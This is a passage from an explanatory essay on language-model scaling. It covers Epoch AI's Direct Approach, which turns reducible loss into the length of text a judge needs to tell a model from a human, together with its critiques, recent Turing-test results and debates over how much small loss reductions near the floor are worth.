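The model has a much lower average loss, but the person is far better at predicting the tokens that depend on understanding. In a comment on the Redwood post, Barnett said that comparing models with people at next-token prediction is like judging a tennis robot by how well it predicts an expert's next muscle movement. The natural test, he said, is whether the robot can play as well as a person. For text, he preferred to test whether a judge can tell a long passage written by the model from one written by a human.

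### Does predicting people require more than human ability?

Models may predict text better than people while being worse at most other things. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that training on human text could still take them past human ability, because predicting a text can require more intelligence than writing it.

Yudkowsky's clearest example is a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer can choose 101 and 113 and multiply them to get 11,413. The predictor sees 11,413 first and has to work out the factors. This is easy with small numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to do it when each prime has 300 digits. A model that guessed the first of these primes digit by digit would have a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit, or 690 nats in total, while a model that could find the factors would have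 a loss of almost zero. Such lists are rare, but Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. A model has to predict the results in a scientific paper and the events in a news story, which the writers only had to observe.

Predicting even human mistakes can require more than human ability. A person makes an error without trying, but a predictor has to know the person well enough to foresee which error. Yudkowsky concludes that models are trained on a task harder than being a human, and that they probably won't solve it by thinking as humans do.

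Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that he agreed with much of this, but that we can learn little about actual models from the difficulty of perfect prediction, because they are nowhere near perfect. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees an encrypted version of the opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is extraordinarily hard, yet a program can win a third of its games by choosing at random. Calling that program impressive because perfect play is hard would be misleading.

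Christiano's reply does not refute Yudkowsky's main point, since the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond human level. But it means that a loss below that of humans is not evidence of superhuman reasoning, because a model can reach such a loss by learning names, idioms and writing styles, as GPT-Neo presumably did.

Christiano also suggested a way to look for the difference. A researcher could ask a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and then ask it to write out, step by step, how a person would reason about the outcome. If the second method gives better predictions, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps in human reasoning. He expected AI to transform the world well before models came close to perfect prediction, so he thought the answer would have to come from experiments on actual models.

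## Turning loss into the number of samples needed to tell model from human

Barnett's preferred test is whether a judge can tell a model's writing from a person's. It can be scored by how much text the judge needs to read to decide. A judge can identify a weak model within a sentence, but might need a whole book to identify a very good one. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) link this length to the reducible loss, and use the link to estimate how much training compute would produce a model capable of scientific research. Epoch AI, where they worked, calls the method the Direct Approach.

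### From imitation to ability

The method assumes that a model is competent at a task if its work is indistinguishable from that of human experts. If a skilled programmer can't tell a model's software projects from those of human experts, even by running them, the model must be able to program, because any defect in its work would let the programmer tell them apart. The reverse isn't true, since a Go program can play superbly and still choose moves that no person would. The compute needed to imitate people at a task is therefore an upper bound on the compute needed to do the task well.

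Barnett and Besiroglu measure imitation by k-performance, the average number of samples a given judge needs to reliably distinguish a model's output from a human expert's. For text, a sample is one token. In their chess example, a sample is one move, and a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify the model. Nearly all games are shorter, so the grandmaster would rarely catch the model in a single game. The model therefore probably plays about as well as a grandmaster.

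### The sequential test

An ideal judge knows the probability that human writers would give to each token, p(x), and the probability that the model would give it, q(x). The judge starts out thinking that either source is equally likely and reads one token at a time. Each token changes the log-odds that a person wrote the text:

log-odds = Σ ln(p(x) / q(x)), summed over the tokens read so far

At 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1, so the judge stops when the log-odds reach ln 9, about 2.20, in either direction. Abraham Wald analysed this procedure, called the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s.

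Suppose a person did write the text. The average change per token is then the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. The judge reaches the right conclusion 90% of the time and the wrong one 10% of the time, so the log-odds at the end average 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. Wald proved that this average equals the average change per token times the average number of tokens, which gives:

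average number of tokens = 1.76 / KL divergence

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the reducible loss as the KL divergence, which is correct only if the floor of the scaling law equals the entropy of the text. Under that assumption, Chinchilla's reducible loss of about 0.25 nats per token means an ideal judge needs about 7 tokens to be 90% sure whether a model or a human wrote the text. The 2024 refit puts the reducible loss at 0.16 nats, which raises the number to 11 tokens. For 99% confidence, the evidence needed rises from 1.76 to 4.50 nats, so the judge needs about 18 tokens at the original 0.25 nats per token.

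### Allowing for human judges

No person could identify Chinchilla's writing from seven tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore divide the evidence a human judge gets from each token by a constant, the slowdown factor. With a slowdown of 50, a judge would need about 350 tokens, the length of a very short blog post.

They propose measuring the slowdown with an experiment. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. The researchers would pay them for speed and for being right about 90% of the time, then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating this with several models would also show whether the slowdown is constant.

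Barnett also suggests a rougher way to estimate the slowdown. Someone who thinks Chinchilla can stay coherent for a tweet, but not for a short blog post, should choose a value of at least 10 but below 50.

### From a required length to compute

K-performance is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, so its growth with compute follows from a scaling law. Ten times the compute multiplies it by 1.43 under the original Chinchilla constants and by 1.51 under the refit. The relationship is a straight line only on logarithmic axes, though Barnett and Besiroglu call it linear. In ordinary units, each extra token of k-performance requires more compute than the last.

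Raising k-performance 1,000-fold, for instance from 350 tokens to 350,000, requires cutting the reducible loss to a thousandth of its value. The table shows how much compute this takes if developers always split it optimally between model size and data.

| Constants | Reducible loss falls as compute to the power | Extra compute for 1,000 times the k-performance |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | −0.154 | 3 × 10¹⁹ times |
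| Refit, 2024 | −0.178 | 7 × 10¹⁶ times |

The two exponents look similar, but over such a long extrapolation the refit lowers the cost by a factor of more than 400.

For example, the target might be an average scientific paper, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5,600 tokens, based on 8.4 pages of 500 words each. If the slowdown is 53, fooling a human judge for 5,600 tokens is equivalent to fooling an ideal judge for about 106, which requires a reducible loss of 1.76/106, or 0.017 nats. That is a fifteenth of Chinchilla's 0.25. Reaching it takes about 45 million times Chinchilla's compute (3 × 10³¹ operations) under the original constants, or about 300,000 times (2 × 10²⁹ operations) under the refit.

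### The inputs and the forecast

Barnett and Besiroglu had no measurements of the slowdown or of the length a model must sustain, so they averaged guesses from Epoch staff. The 15th and 85th percentiles were 9.85 and 289 for the slowdown, and 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for the required length. The table combines these inputs, starting from Chinchilla's compute and reducible loss. The middle row uses the medians that the percentiles imply.

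| Case | Slowdown | Required length in tokens | Reducible loss needed | Compute, original constants | Compute, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 289 | 3,129 | 0.16 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| Middle | 53 | 21,000 | 0.0044 | 10³⁵ | 10³² |
| Hard | 9.85 | 141,714 | 0.00012 | 10⁴⁵ | 10⁴¹ |

A higher slowdown makes the target easier to reach, because a poor judge is easier to fool. In the easy case, the refit implies that Chinchilla could do scientific research in 2022, which is clearly wrong.

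The two extreme rows differ by twenty orders of magnitude under the original constants. If the slowdown and the required length are independent, the middle 80% of the distribution spans about eighteen orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which used biological quantities such as the brain's computing power, for spanning more than twenty. Their method has fewer parts and is easier to test, but with these inputs it is hardly more precise.

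Barnett's own central estimate was narrower, between 10³⁰ and 10³⁵ operations with the algorithms of 2022. He considered 10⁴⁰ a reasonable hard upper bound. Even 10³⁰ is about 26,000 times the compute Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model. Better algorithms would reduce the operations required.

Epoch AI built an interactive model that combines the compute requirement with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI assumes that automating science would be enough to cause such a change. It treats the compute requirement as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to achieve good reasoning with less compute than copying people takes. It therefore moved the whole distribution closer to 10²⁵ operations, reducing the distance to five-sevenths of what it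 was. If the adjustment applies to the exponents, a requirement of 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². The five-sevenths figure is a judgement and doesn't follow from the theory.

With its default settings, the model gives a median date of 2029 and a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Epoch AI says these figures illustrate what extrapolating trends implies and aren't its overall view. An earlier version gave a median of 2033, and Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* tested how changing the inputs moved that date. Multiplying the required length by ten moved it to 2057. Restricting the slowdown mostly to between 2 and 5, which assumes very good judges, moved it to 2076. In a separate version of the code, replacing the original Chinchilla constants with the refit lowered the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ operations and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

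### A target smaller than the error in the floor

In the middle case, the model's loss has to come within 0.0044 nats of the entropy of the text. The refitted estimate of that entropy in *Chinchilla Scaling* has a standard error of 0.03 nats, about seven times that margin, so nobody could confirm from a measured loss that a model had reached the target.

It would be worse if part of the fitted floor were error that this kind of model can never eliminate. If that part were 0.03 nats, an ideal judge would never need more than about 59 tokens on average, however much compute a developer used, and a judge with a slowdown of 53 would never need more than about 3,100. No amount of compute would then be enough to reach most of the lengths that Barnett and Besiroglu consider, and the method would give no upper bound on compute. Barnett doubts that actual transformers would approach the true entropy.

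### Does the evidence build up steadily?

The sequential test was designed for independent samples, but each token in a text depends on the ones before it. To extend the test to text, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that language is stationary, meaning its statistics don't depend on the position in the text, and ergodic, meaning a single long enough sample shows the average behaviour of the whole process. Under these assumptions, the average evidence per token approaches a constant over a long passage, and the formula still works. They acknowledge that real language has neither property but consider the assumption a useful approximation.

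Averaging the divergence over subjects can give a misleading token count. Suppose a model writes exactly like people on nine subjects out of ten, but has a divergence of 0.1 nats per token on the tenth. The average divergence is 0.01, so the formula predicts that an ideal judge needs 176 tokens. But the judge needs only about 18 tokens on the tenth subject and can never identify the model on the others. If the tenth subject is original research, the model's k-performance on the task that matters is a tenth of what its loss suggests.

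Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, accepts the assumption as a reasonable simplification if the forecast is explicitly conditional on it. He asks which texts the process is supposed to cover, since training data can't include texts that nobody has written yet. Measuring the loss separately on scientific papers would account for differences between subjects, but not for future texts. Barnett acknowledges that the Chinchilla constants come from general web text.

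### Is the slowdown constant?

Sempere's sharper objection is to the slowdown factor. He points out that judges who knew they were updating too slowly could estimate by how much and correct for it. A judge with a slowdown of 50 who claims to be 90% sure has seen enough evidence for odds of more than 10⁴⁷ to 1. Such a judge would be right every time and would soon learn to decide earlier.

Barnett and Besiroglu offer another, more believable interpretation, in which the judge notices only one piece of evidence in 50 but weighs it correctly. They say the two interpretations make identical predictions on average. This is true of the average change in the judge's beliefs, but the number of tokens needed differs somewhat. With a divergence of 0.25 nats, a judge who misses most of the evidence needs about 350 tokens, while one who underweights all of it needs about 440. This difference is trivial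 compared with the other uncertainties.

Sempere suspects that human judges also make errors, sometimes taking evidence for one source as evidence for the other. If a judge misreads a fixed share e of the evidence, however strong it is, the average change per token shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. A slowdown factor of 50 then corresponds to misreading 49% of the evidence. At 51%, reading more text would make the judge more confident in the wrong answer, which no slowdown factor could describe.

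Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish in which each of 36 judges put written questions to a person and to ChatGPT 5.2, then tried to identify the person. Judges who relied on language, such as slang or missing commas, were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer and the model could write it too. Judges who looked for known features and limitations of language models did better. More text would probably have helped these judges and misled those who relied on language.

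Experienced readers can be far better at detecting AI text than the slowdown estimates suggest. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), five experts judged 300 articles, and their majority vote was almost always right. By majority vote, they identified every article written by OpenAI's o1-Pro and then disguised to seem human. Two open-source detection programs identified 7% and 23% of those. The experts' most common clue was words that AI models overuse, such as "vibrant" and "crucial".

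K-performance is defined relative to a particular judge, so different judges can have different slowdowns without contradicting the theory. But the forecast needs one distribution for the slowdown, and Convergence Analysis found that replacing typical estimates of the slowdown with estimates for very good judges delays the median date by four decades. The expert study doesn't provide a value for the slowdown, because nobody knows the divergence between those articles and human writing. Models also probably acquire the overused words in post-training, in which case those words are weak evidence about pretraining loss.

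### How long must the imitation last?

Epoch AI bases the required length on that of a scientific paper, reasoning that a model able to produce papers indistinguishable from real ones has automated the work behind them. But a text's length is a poor measure of the thought it required, since a physicist may spend years on an equation that takes up ten tokens. Barnett accepts that research also involves proposing hypotheses, designing experiments and collecting data. He treats the paper as a stand-in for all of it, because producing a genuinely high-quality paper requires doing those things properly.

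That defence works only if the judge can check the quality. Barnett and Besiroglu allow for this by giving the judge tools and unlimited time. But a judge who spends a month trying to reproduce a result is using evidence from outside the text, which the formula doesn't count.

The compute estimate depends heavily on the chosen length. Requiring ten papers instead of one multiplies it by about 3 million under the original constants and by about 400,000 under the refit. Barnett and Besiroglu suggest calibrating the length on games that AI has already mastered. Researchers would use the method to predict the compute needed for human-level play at noughts and crosses, chess and Go, then compare the predictions with the amounts developers used. This would test the method, though a length that works for Go might be a poor guide to the right length for biology.

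### New science

Critics have also objected that an important paper isn't a typical sample from the distribution of existing papers, because it contains something none of them did. On this view, a model that matched the distribution perfectly would only produce fluent variations on known results. Barnett replies that models already write poems and other things that aren't in their training data, and that learning to predict text teaches them the skills needed to produce it. He says the method is meant to estimate when models will be able to reason reliably over long passages, and that the economic effects of such models are a separate question.

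The reply is convincing for work that is mostly reasoning, such as a mathematical proof, but much weaker for experiments. Suppose drugs of a certain kind turn out to work in half of all trials, and nothing written before a trial indicates which ones will. A model that matched the distribution perfectly would write papers reporting success half the time. A judge limited to the text couldn't tell these papers from real ones, but they would provide no evidence about whether any drug works. Each trial's outcome is part of the text's entropy, so a model can reach zero reducible loss without being able to predict it.

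A model that is indistinguishable from human writers is therefore competent at whatever can be worked out from the available text, but scientists also need to find out things that can't be worked out from it. A system could do this by running experiments and reading the results. Its success would then also depend on how well it chose the experiments, which loss on finished papers tests only indirectly.

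### The two directions of the divergence

Pretraining loss is an average over text that people wrote, so the reducible loss is the KL divergence from human text to the model. K-performance concerns text that the model wrote, so the judge's evidence per token is the reverse KL divergence, from the model to human text. Barnett and Besiroglu derive a separate formula for each direction, but the loss gives only the first divergence. Calculating the second would require the probability that human writers would produce each of the model's tokens, which nobody knows.

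The two divergences are nearly equal if the model's probabilities are close to the human ones everywhere, but they can differ greatly if the differences are concentrated in a few places. Suppose a model writes like a person except that one token in a hundred is a choice that a person would make in that position only one time in a million. This barely raises its loss on human text, because the model still gives 99% of its probability to normal choices.

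| Method | Divergence in nats | Tokens an ideal judge needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, using the loss on human text | 0.010 | 175 |
| Formula, using the reverse divergence | 0.082 | 21 |
| Exact calculation for the model's text | – | 89 |

The loss makes the model seem about twice as hard to detect as it is. The reverse divergence makes it seem easier to detect than it is, and Sempere identified the reason in his review. The formula assumes that the judge stops just as confidence reaches the threshold, but here the judge has to wait for the first strange token, which immediately raises confidence far above the threshold.

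The opposite case is a model that writes well but narrowly. Suppose human articles come in four equally common styles and the model has mastered only one. Its loss on the other three could be very high. But a judge who reads one of its articles can infer from the style at most 4 to 1 odds that the model wrote it, or 80% confidence. Even an ideal judge could read the whole article without reaching 90%. Post-training can produce something like this by teaching a model to write in a single style.

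Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, provide a partial answer to the problem. They consider a judge who reads the beginning of a human document followed by k more tokens, which come either from the same document or from the model. The judge's advantage is how much more often they flag the model's continuation than the human one. If d is the divergence per token from human text to the model, the average advantage over a document is limited:

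advantage ≤ √(k × d / 2)

The formula needs only the divergence that the loss measures, because the judge's advantage depends on the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event, and that difference is the same in both directions. A judge who correctly identifies 90% of each kind of continuation has an advantage of 0.8, so k must be at least 1.28/d, which is close to the sequential test's 1.76/d. Such a judge would need at least 127 tokens for the model with the strange tokens. The table's figure of 89 is lower because the judge there can stop as soon as a strange token appears, instead of reading a fixed number of tokens.

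So a low enough loss guarantees that a model is hard to tell from a human in passages of a fixed length, though a model with a high loss can be hard to tell from a human too, as the model with one style shows. Only the guarantee matters for an upper bound on compute, so the choice of direction is a less serious problem than the uncertainty about the floor.

### Later Turing tests and long tasks

In 2023, Barnett and Besiroglu described their method as untested. Turing tests have since provided some relevant evidence, although none measured loss. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025), the judges had no time limit, and only one participant mistook GPT-4 for a person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) used five-minute conversations, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its prompt gave it a human persona.

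*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports these results and a longer follow-up. In the follow-up, judges had 15 minutes and picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, according to *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026). In the five-minute test, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human only 36% of the time when its prompt left out the persona. The prompt changed how easily judges could identify the model without changing its pretraining loss, so k-performance depends on more than that loss.

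An indistinguishable model would score 50%, so a score of 73% also shows that the judges detected a real difference between the model and the people. They drew the wrong conclusion from it, but an ideal judge would have used the same difference to identify the model.

In the Finnish study, 17 of the 36 final verdicts were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, about what guessing would produce. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average. The conversations in these tests were therefore probably much shorter than the thousands of tokens the Direct Approach requires, and most of the judges weren't trained experts. The results are compatible with almost any of the slowdown values that Epoch staff suggested.

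The tests also show that little follows from passing as a person in conversation. According to Dolan, judges took typing errors and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". This is consistent with the assumption that indistinguishability implies competence, because a model that can't be told from a person in small talk has shown competence only at small talk.

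A different weakness is that a model can complete long tasks without first becoming indistinguishable from a human. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported in May 2026 that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete about half of tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. Anthropic could use reinforcement learning, which rewards working code whether or not it looks like a human programmer's. METR warns that its tests are unreliable beyond 16 hours, and the tasks are mostly in software, so this result is still far from automating science.

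We would expect this if the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, but it doesn't confirm the bound, because an upper bound is compatible with any earlier arrival. Refuting it would require a model whose writing expert judges couldn't distinguish from scientists' writing over thousands of tokens, but which couldn't do the reasoning in scientists' papers. The more developers gain from training that doesn't imitate people, the further the bound probably lies above the compute they need, and the less it helps predict when an ability will arrive.

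## Whether small differences near the floor are large differences in ability

The Direct Approach can require a model's loss to come within a few thousandths of a nat of the floor, so it matters how much ability a model gains from small reductions in loss near the floor. Suppose the floor is 1.69 nats per token and two models have losses of 1.78 and 1.74. The second model's total loss is only 2% lower, but its reducible loss (the part above the floor) is 44% lower. These figures alone don't show how far apart the two models are in ability.

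Small differences in loss near the floor could reflect large differences in ability if models learn easy patterns first. A good model's remaining errors would then fall mostly on tokens that require reasoning, and removing even a few of them could change what the model can do. The opposing argument is that most of what remains to be learned is rare facts and arbitrary choices of wording, which help with little except predicting more text. People who hold this view often add that each further reduction in loss takes far more compute than the last, which is true but doesn't show how much ability the reduction adds.

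### Image models that kept improving

The main experiment behind the first view used images. Henighan and colleagues trained transformers to predict web photographs one colour value at a time. Each picture was 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 tokens. They then replaced each model's output layer with a simple classifier that took the last layer's activations, averaged over the picture. They trained the entire network to name the objects in labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, shrunk to the same size. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design on this task alone, starting from random parameters.

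Pretraining barely helped the smallest networks. Larger pretrained networks learned to classify faster, and their error rate fell as a power law in model size. This trend continued well beyond 10 million parameters, even though the loss on predicting images was already close to its floor at that size. Henighan and colleagues concluded that a great deal of information about meaning may lie in the "last few bits" above the floor.

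Their formula for these images shows how much loss was left.

| Parameters | Total loss per token | Reducible loss per token | Reducible loss per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.48 | 0.284 | 874 |
| 10 million | 2.41 | 0.211 | 648 |
| 100 million | 2.36 | 0.156 | 480 |

Between 10 million and 100 million parameters, the total loss falls by only 2%, so a chart of it looks almost flat. The reducible loss falls by 26%, the same proportion as in the previous step. The classifiers' steady improvement is what we would expect if ability depends on the proportion of reducible loss that a model removes, and it is surprising only when compared with the total loss. The "last few bits" also amount to hundreds of nats per image, so the experiment provides little evidence about models that are within a few nats of the floor.

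The meaning of a picture could account for very little of its loss. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so giving a perfect predictor a picture's category would reduce its loss by at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, out of about 6,800 for the whole picture. In another experiment, Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate pictures from captions and compared the loss with and without the caption. Captions reduced a billion-parameter model's loss by about 8 nats per picture on average, roughly a thousandth of the total. Many captions had little to do with their pictures, and larger models benefited slightly more from them.

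This explains how a model could get much better at recognising objects while its average loss hardly moved. Loss can also fall without any improvement in recognition. The fall of 168 nats per image between 10 million and 100 million parameters could come largely from better prediction of texture and shading.

The experiment has two further weaknesses as evidence about loss. Henighan and colleagues note that pretraining may have acted as a regulariser, keeping the network from overfitting the labelled pictures. That would improve classification without any new knowledge of what pictures mean. They also varied the size of the model, which changes capacity as well as loss. Size alone wasn't enough, since the larger networks overfitted without pretraining. But a larger network might make better use of the same pretraining even if its loss were no lower.

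### The argument from what models learn first

*The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), an essay by the writer Gwern prompted by GPT-3, gives the best-known version of the argument for text. It describes what a model learns as its loss falls from 8 bits per character, the loss from guessing bytes at random. The figures are Gwern's rough estimates.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
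| About 5 | How often each letter and the space occur |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, and how punctuation works |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Consistent pronouns and styles, so that a few sentences can sound human |

The early steps lower the loss by whole bits per character because they help with almost every character. Later steps lower it far less, even when the mistakes they remove are obvious to a reader. Gwern's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that can't use gendered pronouns correctly has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit to its total loss on the sentence. The sentence has 73 characters, so the loss of a model that always gets the pronoun right is only 0.014 bits per character lower.

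Longer-range mistakes add even less to the loss. A model might describe a character as alive and, ten sentences later, as dead. Suppose predicting a story requires remembering such a fact once every 3,000 tokens, and a weak model gives the right continuation a probability of one half. Its extra loss is 0.69/3,000, or about 0.0002 nats per token. But a novella of 30,000 tokens has ten such points, so the weak model would write one without a contradiction only about once in a thousand attempts, while a model without the flaw would succeed every time.

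Gwern concludes that the last bits are the most valuable, because predicting them takes causal reasoning, common sense and an understanding of other people's motives. People reportedly reach about 0.7 bits per character, and Gwern argues that a model that matched them would have to understand what they understand. The Redwood experiments have since undermined this part of the argument, because even the very weak models in them predicted text better than people did. A loss below the human level therefore doesn't prove that a model understands what people understand.

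Gwern also asks what further reductions in loss would bring, given how much GPT-3 gained over GPT-2. Between those two models, the loss fell by about a quarter, from 2.30 to 1.73 nats per token. The essay puts the fall at about half because it compares GPT-2's loss in bits (3.3, from a perplexity of about 10) with the 1.73 nats that the formula gives for GPT-3. The correction helps Gwern's case, since a smaller fall in loss accompanied the same jump in ability. The comparison is still rough, because the two figures come from different test texts.

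A bigger problem is that models may learn things in order of how often they are useful rather than how easy they are. In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, a model learns the most frequently used skills and facts first, so the remaining loss comes from rare ones. Some of these require reasoning, such as spotting the flaw in an unusual proof, but others only require memorization, such as the name of a village's mayor in 1953. Gwern's own reasons for doubt include the possibility that a model might keep absorbing literal facts without ever learning to reason, or that teaching it to reason through pretraining might take more text than exists.

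### Fifty nats of evidence

A small gap in loss per token adds up over a long text. If one model's loss is 0.05 nats per token lower than another's, the gap over 1,000 tokens is 50 nats, so the better model gives the whole text a probability e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times as high. This text alone would make you almost certain which model was the better predictor.

The same gap looks much smaller when measured as compression. Fifty nats is 72 bits, or 9 bytes. If the two losses are 1.95 and 1.90 nats per token, the better model compresses the text from about 4,000 bytes to 343, and the other model compresses it to 352.

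The ratio measures how sure we can be that one model predicts better, and it grows with the length of the text. A gap of 0.00005 nats per token would also add up to 50 nats over a million tokens. The ratio doesn't measure how much more the better model can do, because very different improvements can produce the same 50 nats. The table gives three invented examples for the 1,000-token text.

| What the better model has learned | Tokens affected | Probability of the right token, before and after |
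|---|---|---|
| Slightly better guesses everywhere | 1,000 | 50% → 52.6% |
| Ten unusual names | 10 | 0.1% → 15% |
| Ten conclusions that follow from the text | 10 | 0.1% → 15% |

The average loss is the same in all three cases. We would expect better reasoning on a new problem only in the last, and we would have to look at the individual tokens to tell which case we had.

On the recent web pages that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-V3-Base has a loss of 0.366 nats per byte. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, a later release that shares its early training, has a loss of 0.374. Over 1,000 tokens of about four bytes each, the difference of 0.008 nats per byte adds up to 32 nats, or odds of nearly 10¹⁴ to 1 in favour of the older model. It would be rash to conclude from those odds that the older model is more capable, let alone much more capable.

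### Arbitrary choices of wording

The claim that the remaining loss is mostly noise needs qualifying. True randomness in the text is part of its entropy, so if the floor equals the entropy, that randomness adds nothing to the reducible loss. But a model can misjudge how random something is, and correcting that error lowers the reducible loss.

Suppose writers choose "big" 60% of the time and "large" 40% of the time in contexts where either would do, and a model gives each word 50%. Its divergence on those tokens is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.02 nats. If one token in five involves a choice like this, learning the right proportions would lower the average loss by 0.004 nats per token. That is about 17 times the reduction from no longer confusing the living with the dead in the novella example, even though every reader would notice that improvement and almost nobody would notice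 the change in wording.

Gwern could reply that training favours the changes that reduce loss the most, so a model would learn the proportions first and what it had left to learn would be more valuable. This is plausible if such minor patterns run out, but language has a huge number of them, since the right proportions vary with the author, the decade and the subject. A model could go on learning them at every scale alongside more useful things. How the remaining loss divides between the two is an empirical question.

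### What a reduction costs and what it is worth

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws show very poor returns. In the 2020 results of Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss from 6 to 3 took about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute, because the exponent for compute is roughly 0.05, or one twentieth. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy, the data as the eleventh and the number of parameters as the thirteenth.

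Ord says that better algorithms don't change this relationship. They cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year, but each improvement still takes the same multiple of the compute needed for the last one. He adds that under the Chinchilla results, further improvements take even more compute, because the loss curve flattens as it approaches the floor.

The million-fold figure depends on measuring the total loss. Under the original Chinchilla constants, halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute, so the compute required grows as the 6.5th power of the reciprocal of the reducible loss, which is still steep but far less so than the twentieth power. No amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because the result would be below the floor. Someone who believes that ability follows total loss should therefore be much more pessimistic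 about scaling than someone who believes it follows reducible loss.

Ord writes that standard measures of quality improve slowly as resources grow, but that the effects on the world may grow much faster. If a slightly better model can replace far more labour, a reduction in loss could still be worth the large amount of resources it requires. He also notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times that of GPT-3, and that each step brought a very noticeable improvement.

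Under the original Chinchilla constants, increasing compute seventyfold cuts the reducible loss by just under half. If the leaps in ability between models were about equally large, each halving of the reducible loss came with a similar gain in ability, although each halving removed fewer nats than the last. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody measured the leaps on a common scale and GPT-4 also benefited from changes other than compute.

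The table shows how much the size of a difference in ability depends on how loss is converted to ability. It uses the earlier example of a model with Chinchilla's reducible loss, and each of the last three columns is a possible measure of ability.

| Compute | Reducible loss | Nats removed | Times halved | 1 divided by reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.250 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 10× | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.51 | 5.7 |
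| 100× | 0.123 | 0.127 | 1.02 | 8.1 |
| 1,000× | 0.087 | 0.163 | 1.53 | 11.6 |

For the same models, the gain in ability from each tenfold increase in compute depends on how ability relates to reducible loss. The gains shrink if ability depends on the number of nats removed, stay equal if it depends on how many times the reducible loss has halved, and grow if it is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, as k-performance is.

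*Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a forum post, addresses an apparent conflict between scaling laws, which predict tiny differences in loss between similar networks, and the large differences in ability between people. It suggests that near the floor, each small reduction in loss might greatly increase the number of tasks a system can solve. People could then differ greatly in what they can do while differing very little in loss. The post lists this as one of several possible explanations and expresses no confidence in any of them.

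In the theory of Michaud and colleagues, the reducible loss is proportional to n^−α, where n is the number of skills and facts a model has learned. If α is 0.35, the size exponent in the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model must learn about seven times as many skills and facts (2^(1/0.35)) to halve its reducible loss. A small reduction near the floor therefore represents many new skills and facts.

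Each of those skills is rare, however. If we weight each one by how often it helps in ordinary text, the total is the loss removed, and the gains shrink again. So we can't use the theory to judge whether the difference is large until we decide how much a rare skill is worth. Frequency in ordinary text may be a reasonable guide for a chatbot that mostly handles everyday requests, but it is a poor one for a model meant to find errors in proofs, which would constantly use a skill that appears in one web page out of a million.

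Benchmark scores offer some evidence about how loss converts to ability. Across the 31 public models that Huang and colleagues compared, equal falls in loss went with roughly equal rises in average score, which fits the "nats removed" column better than the others. But this holds only over the range of those models, and percentage scores are themselves an arbitrary scale. Going from 90% to 95% may be harder or more valuable than going from 50% to 55%.

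Revenue growth may not show how much small reductions in loss are worth. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a commenter pointed to charts from OpenAI in which compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. If compute caused the revenue, revenue would be nearly proportional to compute, and small reductions in loss would be worth a lot of money. Ord thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford, and he would not have expected ten times the compute in one year to bring ten times the revenue.

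In the thread, Ord thinks that adding compute to pretraining is losing its effectiveness as a way to get more useful abilities. He thinks this could be true even if the scaling law for loss continues to hold, and he is neutral on whether it will. This amounts to an economic judgement that the next reductions in loss will be worth less than they cost. Each reduction could still bring a substantial gain in ability.

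### Which tokens carry the remaining loss

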